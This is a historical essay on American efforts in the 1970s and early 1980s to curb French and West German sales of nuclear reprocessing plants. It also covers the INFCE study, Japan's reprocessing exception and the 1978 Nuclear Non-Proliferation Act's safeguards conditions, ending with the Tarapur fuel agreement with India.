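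After the secret programme became public, critics in West Germany said that Brazil had misused their country's technology. Bandarra replies that the secret programme and the one West Germany supplied had separate institutions and budgets. That makes a direct diversion of equipment less likely, but engineers could still have taken what they learned from one programme to the other. Even the London Guidelines' rule on copied plants would have helped little, because West Germany had sold Brazil jet nozzles and the secret programme used centrifuges.

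## Why did France stop selling reprocessing plants before West Germany did?

In late 1974, before West Germany signed with Brazil, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission ordered a reprocessing plant at Chashma, Pakistan, from the French company SGN. SGN had earlier worked on Israel's nuclear weapons programme. France announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany stopped new sales in June 1977. In 1978 France also gave up the Chashma contract.

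### A contract neither side would cancel

By September 1975 the French had told Washington that they would not cancel the Pakistani contract, but Giscard promised not to oppose American efforts to talk Pakistan out of it. Sarkar gives two reasons why Giscard wanted Pakistan to cancel. French industry could not demand compensation from its own government for the lost business, and the Gaullists could not accuse him of giving in to the Americans. The worry about compensation was realistic, since a Canadian company sued its government after losing a contract in India in 1976. The same approach worked with South Korea, which gave up a similar French plant in January 1976 under American pressure.

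Pakistan was harder to persuade. *Demarche to Pakistan on Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (Atherton, 1976) shows that American officials wanted their objections on record before the IAEA's board considered the safeguards agreement in late February. In March Kissinger asked Sauvagnargues for at least a delay. In a letter reproduced in a State Department telegram, he argued that Pakistan was seeking a much larger plutonium capability than South Korea had, and had no economic need for it. Sauvagnargues replied that the Americans had had almost a year to raise the matter with Pakistan, and he called their campaign against French exports "tendentious". France, Pakistan and the IAEA signed the safeguards agreement on 18 March. In *Letter from Bhutto to Ford, 30 March 1976*, Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto (1976), insisted that the programme was peaceful and went back almost two decades.

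Kissinger was less sure of his case in private. In July he told his staff that the United States had no "really legitimate basis" for objecting if Pakistan wanted to reprocess its own fuel at home. He suggested a deal modelled on one that West Germany had just made with Iran. France would sell Pakistan reactors now, put off the reprocessing plant for 15 to 25 years and then insist on owning part of it. The United States would supply some reactor components and cheap credit, and offer Pakistan A-7 attack aircraft.

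Kissinger hoped this would "buy off" the French, who could earn more from reactors than from a reprocessing plant, although SGN itself would not earn more. In *Kissinger's Interim Decisions Regarding Pakistan's Nuclear Acquisition*, National Security Council staff members Elliott and Oakley (1976) thought it worth trying but doubted it offered enough. France was already free to sell reactors to Pakistan, and Pakistan wanted a nuclear capability comparable to India's, including the possibility of a bomb.

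In August Kissinger went to Lahore to see Bhutto and then on to France. When reporters asked him about a new American law against aid to countries that imported reprocessing plants, he said it might apply to Pakistan, and newspapers reported this as a threat. Jacques Chirac, the Gaullist prime minister of France, rejected any discussion with Washington about the contract as an infringement of French sovereignty. An Indian diplomat in Washington said that if Bhutto gave up the plant now, it would look like "abject surrender".

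Both leaders had sounded more flexible in private. On 11 September Kissinger told the Pakistani ambassador, Yaqub Khan, that Giscard had said the French would "cave" but Bhutto would not, while Bhutto had said that he would but the French would not. Yaqub answered that Bhutto had never offered to break the agreement. Kissinger wondered whether he had received "a gentlemanly putoff", according to the State Department's *The Pakistan Nuclear Reprocessing Issue* (1976).

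He probably had. Either leader could safely offer to follow the other if he was confident that the other would not go first. Giscard protected himself at home by leaving the decision to the buyer, but this also let Bhutto keep the contract in force by doing nothing.

### A computer for French weapons designers

Besides credit for reactors, Washington could offer France access to advanced computers. In 1975 the American company Control Data applied for a licence to export a CYBER 76, one of the most powerful computers of its time, to the military division of the CEA, France's atomic energy commission. French scientists wanted it to design nuclear weapons. A presidential directive of 1964 ruled out such help because France had not committed its nuclear forces to NATO, and American officials had already discouraged IBM from selling the French a similar machine.

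On 15 May 1976, two days before Giscard began a state visit, Kissinger recommended an exception. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he wrote that approval would let Ford show he wanted closer military cooperation while asking for French cooperation on nuclear exports in return. He believed approval "could facilitate French cooperation" in tightening the suppliers' guidelines on reprocessing plants. He advised Ford to tell the French only after "satisfactory discussions".

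This memorandum shows that Kissinger hoped for something in return for the computer. Sarkar reads it as a clear statement of a quid pro quo, but the evidence that France limited its exports in return is thin. Kissinger mostly argued that a refusal would offend France without stopping its weapons programme. He had also hinted at approval long before, and the French had ordered the machine because of that hint. The officials Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reported this in 1975 in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. They doubted that one computer gave Washington enough leverage to change France's position on exports.

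Ford then gave up what leverage he had. According to the State Department's record, he told Giscard on 17 May that "I have made the decision" about the computer, just after the two presidents had agreed to leave their main discussion of reprocessing until the next day. In that discussion Giscard said that he did not want France to cause proliferation and would probably accept a ban on all sales of reprocessing plants if the question were still open. But he did not know what the other suppliers would do, "especially Germany" (State Department record, 18 May).

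Other American favours are just as hard to connect with a particular French decision. At Martinique in December 1974, Giscard asked for more help with French missiles and underground nuclear tests, and Ford agreed. When Ford and Kissinger discussed early the next year what they wanted in exchange, Ford mentioned cooperation on energy, according to the State Department. In the autumn of 1975 Washington also agreed to the French requests about reactor sales to the Soviet Union and American reactor licences. American officials hoped for restraint in return, but France went ahead with the Pakistani safeguards agreement in March 1976. The favours probably made it easier for Giscard to work with the Americans, but they did not make him overrule Chirac.

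### Giscard takes over export policy

Chirac resigned in late August 1976, and Giscard replaced him with a loyal ally, Raymond Barre. The new foreign minister, Louis de Guiringaud, was more committed to non-proliferation than Sauvagnargues had been. Giscard then set up a council on nuclear export policy, which he chaired. The CEA now needed the council's approval for its foreign business, including the technology it promised to buyers and the loans that came with it. This gave the foreign ministry a say in decisions that the CEA had largely made alone.

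The CEA's head, André Giraud, was unhappy with the direction of policy. In November he told his staff that "less avowable" motives lay behind the international concern about proliferation, and that a ban on reprocessing would eventually bring nuclear power to a halt. The PSU (1977), a small left-wing party that opposed nuclear power, reprinted his warning.

Meanwhile, Guiringaud had told Ford on 1 October that France wanted its policy to look independent, even though it was coordinating with Washington, because Giscard could not appear to accept "a line already set out by the United States". According to the State Department's record, he asked for ten to twelve days' notice of any American statement so that France could announce its policy first. Ford was campaigning for election and wanted credit for a non-proliferation policy of his own, but he let France go first. France published a set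 of principles on 11 October.

This courtesy seems to have mattered more than the computer. Guiringaud told Kissinger in December that France would have found it harder to make its declaration after an American one, and Kissinger replied that Ford had paid "some price" for waiting. Another State Department record, of this conversation, is the best evidence that American diplomacy affected the French decision. Giscard already wanted to change the policy, and the Americans made it easier for him to change it without looking weak.

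France announced its moratorium in mid-December 1976, after the council's third meeting. (Sarkar's article mistakenly gives the year as 1974 in one passage, but 1976 elsewhere.) France would sell no more reprocessing plants, but it would guarantee fuel to every country that bought a French reactor, so that buyers would not need their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. The New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *French nuclear decision* (1976) that the Pakistani contract was apparently exempt.

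The moratorium also cost France less than it would have cost West Germany. France had mastered the whole fuel cycle, so it lost only part of a contract's value and could still sell customers the service of reprocessing their spent fuel on French soil. Guiringaud planned to offer Iran this service. The CEA also began to invest in technology that would be harder to misuse, such as a new reactor fuel called Caramel, which it hoped to supply to Iraq in place of highly enriched uranium. A review in La Vie des idées (2016) of a book on French policy by the political scientist Florent Pouponneau describes the export controls of these years as limited and ambivalent, which fits a government that still wanted to sell reactors widely.

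### What could Washington offer Bonn?

West Germany had no nuclear weapons programme that needed American computers or missile technology. It already belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Zangger Committee, so, as Sarkar points out, the Americans had made less effort to win it over. Its private firms were also harder to bind through a bargain between governments. Although West Germany depended on the United States for its defence, Washington could hardly threaten to withdraw that protection over an export licence.

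On 23 May 1976, a few days after Giscard's visit to Washington, Kissinger told Genscher that the French president seemed ready for a moratorium. Genscher called this "a very difficult question" and asked whether Kissinger had been in the room when Giscard said it. When they discussed a West German sale of reactors to Iran, Hermes warned that France would take the order if West Germany did not. Kissinger answered that the French had told him "the opposite", that the West Germans were pushing them. The State Department record of this exchange shows that each government could use its rival to excuse its own sales.

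West Germany signed a nuclear agreement with Iran on 4 July. The agreement prepared for Kraftwerk Union to supply two reactors and mentioned the fuel cycle only in general terms. In a secret exchange of letters, West Germany said it was "prepared to co-operate" on enrichment and reprocessing plants if Iran needed them once several power stations were running, which would be at least ten years away. Iran was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Shah believed this entitled it to any civilian nuclear technology.

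Iran had only a conditional promise, whereas Brazil had an agreement to build the plants. The Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance to Iran* therefore goes a little too far in saying that Bonn had granted Iran the same full fuel cycle as Brazil. The letters were also not entirely secret from Washington, since Hermes had described the part about reprocessing to Kissinger in May. Kissinger first objected but had accepted the arrangement by July. He noted that Iran would have to wait until about 1990 and that West Germans would own and run part of any plant.

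Bonn would keep discussing a moratorium only if it exempted the Iranian and Brazilian deals, which would have removed most of its immediate purpose. In October Kissinger told Guiringaud that if France and the United States acted together, "the Germans cannot resist us," but West Germany held out for another eight months. After the French announcement, some senior officials in Bonn doubted that a West German moratorium would matter, because they thought Carter's opposition to reprocessing would make any new sale impossible anyway.

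West Germany announced its moratorium on sales of reprocessing plants in June 1977 but exempted Brazil. It also quietly ended the plan for reprocessing in Iran. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had already sent Brazil the plans for its pilot plant, so the moratorium gave up only future orders, which West Germany had little chance of winning.

### The end of the Chashma contract

France still had to resolve its existing deal with Pakistan. In December 1976 Guiringaud told Kissinger that France would almost certainly not make such a deal now, but would not go back on its signature. "We want to get rid of it if the Pakistanis can take the initiative," he said. The only work under way was groundwork that would also suit another kind of plant. Kissinger repeated an earlier American offer to arrange credit if Pakistan bought a power station instead, "so French industry would not suffer".

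On 17 December he told Yaqub Khan that the French "would not be heartbroken" if Pakistan cancelled or delayed. He again offered the A-7 aircraft and perhaps a reactor, "even a French reactor", on American credit. Yaqub replied that Pakistan could not cancel, that Bhutto saw postponement as almost the same as cancelling, and that the matter should wait until after Pakistan's elections (State Department's *Pakistan Reprocessing*). Early in 1977 Britain's foreign ministry, the FCO, also thought Pakistan was unlikely to agree before its March elections (FCO 1977). General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who overthrew Bhutto in July, also wanted the plant.

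France had to cancel the contract itself in 1978, which Giscard had been trying to avoid since 1975. Washington helped by saying little. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, advised a "low profile" because publicity would "severely embarrass" Giscard, according to a news report on DefenceTalk. That September a member of Giscard's staff told American diplomats that Pakistan was determined to finish the plant and was looking for another supplier, the US Embassy in Paris reported in *Elysee views reprocessing issues*.

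Sarkar concludes that American policy only partly succeeded, and that it worked better with France than with West Germany. One reason it fell short is that SGN is believed to have given Pakistan the plant's blueprints before France withdrew. A former French official argued that the sale could not have been very dangerous, because Pakistan failed to build the plant even with the blueprints. But nobody could have known that when France signed the contract, and Pakistan may have failed because the French stopped helping. A description quoted by the National Security Archive says the French left an "empty shell" at Chashma that stayed that way for decades.

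"Partial success" may be too harsh a verdict on the results for reprocessing alone. Neither Chashma nor the plant promised to Brazil gave its buyer plutonium in these years, and France and West Germany had both stopped taking new orders. The phrase describes American influence more fairly, since Giscard's victory over Chirac did much to change French policy and Brazil's lack of money did much to stop the West German plant. The moratoriums covered only reprocessing, and Pakistan was already working on centrifuges.

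## Could buyers be persuaded to give up plutonium?

A country could build its own reprocessing plant without French or West German help, and several intended to, because nuclear planners expected plutonium to become an ordinary fuel. The American government therefore tried to change what buyers wanted as well as what suppliers would sell.

### The plutonium economy

Planners feared a shortage of uranium, because ordinary reactors get most of their energy from the scarce uranium-235. A breeder reactor runs on plutonium and turns uranium-238 into more plutonium than it consumes, so in principle it can use nearly all mined uranium. The first breeders would need plutonium from the spent fuel of ordinary reactors, and every breeder would need a reprocessing plant to recover the plutonium it made. Until breeders were ready, utilities could also use plutonium in the fuel of their existing reactors,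 which was called thermal recycling. The "plutonium economy" meant a future in which utilities would buy and ship plutonium as routinely as uranium.

The US government had encouraged commercial reprocessing for two decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008) dates the policy to 1956, when Atomic Energy Commission chairman Lewis Strauss announced a programme to bring private companies into reprocessing. In 1970 Allied-General Nuclear Services began a large plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. But General Electric gave up its own plant in Illinois in 1972, so the industry was in trouble before any president objected to it.

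The case for breeders depended on the price of uranium. Suppose, using rough, partly invented numbers, that a breeder costs $400 million more to build than an ordinary reactor of the same size, and its owner pays 10 per cent a year on the difference, or $40 million. A large ordinary reactor uses roughly 400,000 pounds of uranium oxide a year. If we ignore other fuel costs, the breeder pays for itself only when uranium oxide costs more than $100 a pound. At $40 a pound, it saves only $16 million a year. A government that expected a severe shortage, or feared that a foreign supplier might cut it off, could still reasonably want breeders.

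### Giving it up at home first

In 1976 Robert Seamans, the head of the American energy research agency, urged President Ford to support a major reprocessing programme in the United States that foreigners could join. Scowcroft and Cannon reported in *Possible Presidential Statement and New U.S. Initiatives to Reduce Proliferation* that Seamans wanted the programme to be the centrepiece of Ford's policy against the spread of nuclear weapons.

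That September Scowcroft, Cannon and Lynn, in *Nuclear Policy*, gave Ford four options:

- continue to encourage reprocessing at home and resist its spread abroad, without major new measures;
- resist much harder abroad, but help industry build up reprocessing at home;
- allow it at home, and support it abroad, only if its safety, safeguards and economic benefits could be clearly demonstrated;
- oppose it everywhere.

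An obvious weakness of the second option was that the United States would be asking South Korea, Pakistan, Taiwan and Iran to forgo something it was developing for itself. Scowcroft and his colleagues thought either of the last two options could make these countries easier to persuade by removing that objection. But they doubted that even complete American abstention would stop France, West Germany or Britain from going ahead. The second option would also cost more than $1 billion by 1985, and critics could call it a bailout of Barnwell, which belonged to Allied Chemical, Gulf Oil and Royal Dutch Shell. The State and Defense Departments and most of Ford's advisers preferred the third option, and Ford approved it.

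The United States gave up little by forgoing reprocessing, which Scowcroft and colleagues called "useful but not crucial" to nuclear power for the next 10 to 20 years. The country had plenty of coal and enriched its own uranium. Japan had neither advantage, so it would have given up far more by doing the same.

While campaigning for president, Jimmy Carter promised in San Diego on 25 September to stop Barnwell until it was needed and safe, and then to let it run only as a multinational plant, according to an account published by PBS. Ford (1976) announced his own policy in *Statement on Nuclear Policy* on 28 October, five days before the election. He said that the United States should no longer regard reprocessing as "a necessary and inevitable step". He postponed its commercial use at home until the world could deal with the risks, and asked all nations to avoid exporting enrichment and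 reprocessing technology for at least three years.

Carter (1977) went further on 7 April 1977. In *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*, he deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused Barnwell any federal money or encouragement. He also delayed the commercial use of breeders and moved research money to fuel cycles that gave no direct access to bomb material. The State Department had argued that the domestic programme, "more than any other element", would show other countries what Washington intended, and that the United States had no economic need to proceed.

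Carter's officials could not agree on how to treat existing reprocessing plants abroad. Britain was enlarging its plant at Windscale, France was operating a commercial plant, West Germany was running a pilot plant, and Japan was about to test one. In the interagency paper *Activities, Facilities and Technologies Involving Direct Access to Weapons Useable Material*, published by the Office of the Historian, officials warned that if Washington opposed all of these, its allies might go ahead anyway and leave it isolated. Carter said publicly that he was not trying to impose his will on these four countries. This was prudent, but it let countries that had already built plants keep them while everyone else was asked to do without.

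### Persepolis and Article IV

Three days after Carter's statement, about 500 scientists, officials and industry executives from 41 countries met at Persepolis in Iran to discuss the transfer of nuclear technology. Raein (1977), who covered the conference for the Associated Press, reported that it adopted a resolution against the new American policy. According to the resolution, most countries saw nuclear power as their only route to energy independence, and those without much uranium could achieve it only with breeder reactors. The delegates doubted that Carter's restrictions would stop the spread of weapons. They also accused the United States of unilaterally setting aside the part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that promotes the exchange of nuclear know-how, and said this weakened confidence in American promises to supply fuel.

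Sigvard Eklund, the director general of the IAEA, told the conference that Carter's proposals "violate Article 4", which he said allowed no impediment to the free flow of knowledge between members. He overstated the treaty, because its wording, the "fullest possible" exchange, leaves some room for refusal and does not entitle anyone to a particular plant. But Iran had a serious grievance, because the suppliers did not want to sell it a reprocessing plant even though it had accepted full-scope safeguards.

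The resolution was weaker on uranium enrichment. It called enrichment an American monopoly and said the supply was therefore less secure than that of oil. Yet an Iranian official at the same conference said his country had arranged to buy 30,000 tons of enriched uranium over 16 years from the United States, France and several other countries to avoid depending on one seller.

### Fuel instead of plants

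The suppliers replied that a country could have nuclear electricity without handling plutonium. Ford had urged them to offer "fuel services, instead of sensitive technology or facilities", and said they had a special obligation to customers that accepted restraints. He proposed binding letters of intent to supply these countries with fuel, and was prepared to give them fresh fuel in return for an agreement on what happened to their spent fuel. Carter promised more enrichment capacity and legislation to guarantee deliveries. France's fuel guarantee of December 1976 followed the same reasoning.

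This answered the economic part of the complaint well, but it required buyers to trust the United States, which had stopped signing enrichment contracts in 1974. Ford admitted that American capacity had been fully committed ever since. He also warned that customers feared arbitrary new controls on contracts they had already signed, and Congress imposed such controls in its 1978 export law.

By February 1980 many governments thought American policy was increasing the uncertainty it was supposed to remove, and so encouraging others to build their own fuel plants, according to *Nonproliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond* (Vance and Smith 1980). Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, wrote this memorandum, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent it to the president. Three months later officials told Carter that the United States had generally met its commitments and that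 the nuclear market had worked reasonably well. Both judgements can be right, because a buyer planning a reactor that would run for 30 years had to consider future American laws as well as past deliveries.

### A study that bound nobody

Carter also proposed that governments study the problem together in an International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE). His officials hoped that governments would pause their sensitive projects while they looked for safer alternatives. The leaders of the main Western economies accepted the proposal "in principle" in London in May 1977.

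The evaluation opened in Washington that October on terms that nearly everyone could accept. It would be a technical study rather than a negotiation, and its results would not bind anyone. According to the European Commission's *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980), the participants also agreed that it would not jeopardise their existing fuel policies or contracts. Carter's pause therefore depended on each government's goodwill.

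Eight working groups did the research. Countries volunteered to chair them:

| Working group's subject | Co-chairs |
|---|---|
| Supply of fuel and heavy water | Canada, Egypt, India |
| Supply of enrichment | France, West Germany, Iran |
| Long-term assurances of supply | Australia, Philippines, Switzerland |
| Reprocessing and plutonium recycling | Japan, United Kingdom |
| Fast breeders | Belgium, Italy, Soviet Union |
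| Spent fuel | Argentina, Spain |
| Waste | Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| Advanced fuel cycles and reactors | South Korea, Romania, United States |

The 22 co-chairs formed a coordinating committee under an American, Abram Chayes. The study began with 40 countries and ended with 66, including India, Pakistan, Brazil, Israel and South Africa, none of which belonged to the London group. By the time of the final conference in Vienna in February 1980, the working groups had held 134 meetings. These figures come from Skjoldebrand, in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, who coordinated the IAEA's technical work for the study. (An article in the journal *Energy Policy*, *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980), counts only 61 meetings and 46 countries, but the IAEA provided the administrative services for the meetings and was in a better position to know.)

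The groups worked by consensus, without votes, and their reports included no dissenting opinions. According to the closing communiqué, this did not mean that every member agreed with every word. The reports also made no policy recommendations.

The arrangement gave buyers who had been excluded from the secret London meetings an equal place in the discussion. It also let Japan and Britain, which both wanted to reprocess on a large scale, lead the group that assessed reprocessing. The United States led only the group on alternatives, jointly with two other countries.

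### What the working groups found

In March 1980, *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980) set out the results for the American nuclear regulator. The results largely supported Carter on recycling. Putting plutonium into ordinary reactors would save little money at best. Utilities could store spent fuel safely for long periods, and disposing of it without reprocessing seemed realistic. Some countries still wanted to recycle plutonium because it would make them less dependent on imported uranium.

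The groups were more favourable to breeders. They thought countries could be operating a significant number by 2000, and that the economic advantage could be considerable if construction and fuel costs fell far enough. Vance and Smith reported a consensus that countries should keep the breeder option open, but also that breeders would not suit countries with small electricity grids and little nuclear experience.

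The forecasts made breeders look more urgent. The participants expected the non-communist world to have 850 to 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, and to need 117,000 to 208,000 short tons of uranium oxide that year. Mines could produce about 50,700 tons a year in 1978. Under the best conditions, they might reach 143,000 to 156,000 in the 1990s, before known deposits began to run out. The industry would probably cope until 2000, but demand at the upper end of the forecast would exceed even the best year's production. The US Department of Energy expected only 550 to 750 gigawatts for 2000.

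Carter had hoped for a technical solution to the risk of misuse, but the groups did not find one. They considered measures such as "spiking" fuel (making it so radioactive that it is dangerous to handle) and keeping plutonium mixed with uranium throughout reprocessing. These measures would do much to stop thieves but little to stop a government that owned the plant. The groups considered safeguards more important, and thought institutions such as multinational plants and international plutonium storage might matter even more. They did not rank the fuel cycles by risk. The breeder group even estimated that, in the long term, its fuel cycle would pose no greater danger of diversion than one without reprocessing.

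All sides could find passages in the study to support their positions. Hanrahan wrote partly to correct people who claimed that the United States had endorsed the passages favourable to reprocessing. The European Commission concluded that the study had justified its policy of keeping open the options of reprocessing, recycling and breeders, and that radically new fuel cycles were unlikely to bring the results Washington hoped for.

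Nonpro Archive's *INFCE Status Report* lists the gains and losses that American officials saw in November 1979. They counted four gains: the admission that thermal recycling had only marginal economic benefits, and agreement that developing countries had limited need for reprocessing and breeders, that spent fuel could be disposed of directly, and that research reactors should use less highly enriched uranium. The losses included "grossly exaggerated" growth forecasts, estimates of uranium supply that were much too low, and a strong economic case for breeders. The officials also thought the reports played down the dangers of plutonium and relied too easily on safeguards and vague "institutional measures".

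### The forecasts and what happened

The Americans were right that the forecasts were too high, though their own were too high as well. The IAEA reported that in 1980 alone, industrial countries cut their projections for nuclear growth to 30 per cent below those they had given INFCE a year earlier. In 2000 the world had about 350 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, less than half of INFCE's low forecast for the non-communist countries alone. The price of uranium fell from more than $40 a pound in the late 1970s to below $10 in the early 1990s. At that price the breeder in the earlier example would save its owner $4 million a year, against an extra cost of $40 million.

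INFCE's design helps explain the error. The forecasts drew heavily on national estimates, so governments that wanted breeders supplied some of the figures used to judge whether the world needed them. Under the consensus rule, the Americans could object to these figures but not remove them. A smaller panel of independent experts might have produced better forecasts, but Japan and France would have had less reason to accept its conclusions on thermal recycling.

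INFCE calmed the dispute for two years but did not persuade the main advocates of plutonium to stop. Vance and Smith conceded that when participants disagreed, usually only a small minority shared the American view. The clearest successes came from direct pressure on particular buyers. South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on the United States for their security, gave up their reprocessing plans. Officials saw no real progress with India, Pakistan or South Africa.

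Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, finds that American efforts in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan had mixed results. He blames the mixed results on Washington's habit of putting other interests first, and argues that underlying trends influenced the buyers' decisions more than diplomacy did. The later fall in uranium prices fits his second point, because it weakened the case for breeder reactors more than any study did.

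### An exception for Japan

Japan was the hardest test of the American policy. It had little fuel of its own, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda described its nuclear goals as a matter of "life and death". Japan had also nearly finished a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai Mura. But the plant would reprocess fuel supplied by the United States, which had the right to forbid this.

The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) describes US deliberations over Japan's reprocessing plant in the summer of 1977. The State Department considered letting the plant run as a test site for safeguards, or letting it reprocess a limited amount of fuel while Japan experimented with coprocessing, which leaves the plutonium mixed with uranium. Carter suggested a third option, rebuilding the plant first so that it could do only coprocessing experiments. Japan disliked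 the delay this would cause, and Carter accepted the second option.

In return, Japan postponed a plant for turning its plutonium into solid oxide, on which it had already paid a West German company $5 million, and promised to take no major steps towards a larger reprocessing plant during INFCE. Japanese officials later stressed that converting Tokai Mura to coprocessing would be difficult.

In 1980 Smith proposed replacing case-by-case decisions with multi-year approvals for Japan and Western Europe. He argued that Japan could already make weapons-grade material, and that obstructing it would badly damage an alliance while doing little to stop proliferation elsewhere. Japan had also agreed to pay 27 per cent of the construction costs of new British and French reprocessing plants, according to the National Security Archive's *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions* (1980), a decision paper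 written for Carter. Japan could face large penalties if Washington stopped it from sending fuel to those plants.

Smith admitted that his plan was discriminatory, but said American policy always had been. The alternatives, he wrote, were to export nothing or to treat "Iraq and Libya like Japan and Germany". Gerald Oplinger, of the National Security Council staff, thought Smith was conceding too much. He expected three planned plants in Europe and Japan to produce several hundred tons of surplus plutonium by 2000. He also noted that the United States controlled more than half of the spent fuel available to the new British and French plants and nearly all of the fuel for the Japanese one, so strict use of its veto could make the plants bad investments. According to another passage in the White House criticism, preserved by the National Security Archive, Japan and Europe mattered because they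 would set "an extremely influential example".

Carter lost the election before the question was settled. In 1987 the Reagan administration agreed to give Japan advance consent to reprocess, and Congress approved this the following year. The surplus Oplinger had feared appeared. By 2017 Japan owned 48 tons of separated plutonium, about 11 of them in Japan, and its Monju breeder reactor had run for only 250 days in more than 20 years. Japan has not made a weapon, so Smith was right about the direct risk. But South Korea, which still needed American permission, asked why it could not do what Japan did. The United States had no answer that a Korean government would find fair.

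### The Committee on Assurances of Supply

Buyers still wanted a guarantee of supply that no single government could withdraw. Yugoslavia, with some encouragement from Britain, promoted a universal code of nuclear trade that would treat all countries alike. American officials feared that most countries would use talks on such a code to loosen export controls. In 1980 the IAEA nevertheless created a Committee on Assurances of Supply to look for common principles. According to the IAEA's record, France told that year's general conference that it wanted an organised market with guaranteed supplies at reasonable prices, and respect for national decisions about the fuel cycle.

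The United Nations recorded that members of the committee agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus and adopted a flexible programme of work under eight provisional headings. Consensus was harder to reach here than in INFCE because suppliers would have to abide by the result. A guarantee was valuable to buyers only if it limited a supplier's freedom to refuse, and the London suppliers wanted to keep that freedom. In 1987 a speaker at the IAEA's general conference complained that the committee had failed after more than five years. He added that the more developing countries complied with their treaty obligations, the less they benefited from nuclear energy. The committee suspended its work that year without agreeing on principles.

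### American reprocessing since Carter

President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing in the United States on 8 October 1981. Allied abandoned Barnwell that month, having decided that reprocessing was commercially impractical and that private companies could not carry the project alone. The Congressional Research Service records that in 1993 President Bill Clinton returned to a policy of not encouraging the civilian use of plutonium, but kept existing American commitments to Western Europe and Japan. George W. Bush's administration revived government interest in reprocessing, with methods it hoped would make the plutonium harder to misuse.

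The law has allowed companies to apply for a reprocessing licence since Reagan's decision, and cost has been the main obstacle. *Tribute to Jimmy Carter* (2024), by SRS Watch, a group that campaigns against plutonium projects in South Carolina, wrongly credits Carter with a prohibition that has held ever since, though it also mentions Reagan's reversal and research funding under President Joe Biden. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to evaluate reprocessing and recommend a national policy for spent fuel, which brought the government closer to its position before 1976. As of 2026, the United States has no operating commercial reprocessing plant.

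## Could the United States impose full-scope safeguards alone?

In September 1977 the London suppliers again failed to agree on full-scope safeguards. Six months later Congress made them a condition of American nuclear exports without waiting for the other suppliers. Several leading members of Congress expected that a firm American rule would lead buyers to accept the safeguards and other suppliers to require them. The Carter administration feared that buyers would look for other suppliers or learn to make nuclear fuel themselves. The State Department's lawyers described this disagreement in a memorandum that the U.S. Senate (1980) printed in the record of its hearings on fuel for India, which by then had become the first serious test of the law.

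### Cutting off aid

Congress had started by restricting foreign aid. In 1976 it adopted Senator Stuart Symington's amendment, which barred economic and military aid to countries that bought or sold enrichment or reprocessing plants, unless the buyer accepted full-scope safeguards and the plants came under multilateral management where possible. Under Senator John Glenn's 1977 amendment, a country could lose aid for importing a reprocessing plant even under safeguards, and a non-nuclear-weapon state could lose aid for exploding a nuclear device. The president could waive these penalties.

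The United States used the Symington amendment against Pakistan, which was secretly building a centrifuge plant. In March 1979 American officials were preparing to tell key members of Congress how they would phase out aid, according to NonProArchive's *Carter Admin Told Pakistan It Knew About Its Enrichment Program; Discussed Weapons* (1979). After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States wanted to help Pakistan again. Congress let aid resume in 1981 although the centrifuge programme continued. That October the Senate voted 51–45 for another Glenn amendment, which would end aid to Pakistan or India if either exploded a nuclear device (Voteview, *97th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*, 1981). Pakistan could keep its aid while it enriched uranium, as long as it did not test a bomb.

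### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act

Aid was no threat to a country that received little of it, but many countries depended on American reactor fuel. U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (1978), which Carter signed on 10 March, set six conditions for exports of nuclear material, reactors and sensitive technology:

- IAEA safeguards on the export, on earlier exports under the same agreement and on the material produced with them;
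- no use in nuclear explosives or in research on them;
- adequate physical security;
- no transfer to another country without American approval;
- no reprocessing of the fuel without American approval;
- the same conditions on anything the buyer makes with exported sensitive technology.

A separate section made full-scope safeguards a condition of exports to non-nuclear-weapon states after a grace period. The condition applied to any licence application filed after 10 September 1979. It also applied to earlier applications if the first shipment "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980, and lawyers later argued over the words "would occur".

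The Act went further than the London Guidelines in several ways.

| | London Guidelines | 1978 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Plants the buyer built itself | No general requirement for safeguards | Safeguards on all peaceful plants after the grace period |
| Reprocessing of supplied fuel | Supplier should try to get a say | American approval |
| Buyer explodes a device | Suppliers consult on a response | American exports end |
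| Another supplier sells a reprocessing plant | "Restraint" | American exports to that supplier can end |

The penalty in the last row could have affected France and West Germany, but it covered only agreements made after the Act became law, so it did not apply to West Germany's earlier contract with Brazil.

Congress also told the president to renegotiate existing agreements for nuclear cooperation. New agreements had to keep safeguards on American supplies for as long as the buyer held them, even if the agreement ended. They also had to give the United States the right to demand its supplies back if a non-nuclear-weapon state exploded a device or ended IAEA safeguards. Old agreements could continue in the meantime, but each shipment still needed a licence that met the new export conditions, so the United States could refuse fuel to a buyer whose agreement was still valid.

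The Act offered buyers a fuel guarantee in return for its restrictions. The president was to seek an international fuel authority and propose an interim stockpile of low-enriched uranium. To benefit, a non-nuclear-weapon state would have to accept full-scope safeguards, build no new enrichment or reprocessing plants and put any existing ones under international control. Governments never created the authority, so buyers faced the restrictions without the guarantee.

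### What the United States had promised India

The Tarapur power station near Bombay had two American reactors. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all their enriched uranium for 30 years. India promised to use no other fuel there, to accept safeguards on it, and not to reprocess it without American agreement. The United States had also helped pay for the plant with a 40-year loan at 0.75 per cent interest. After its 1974 nuclear test, India also promised to use American fuel only for the needs of the power station.

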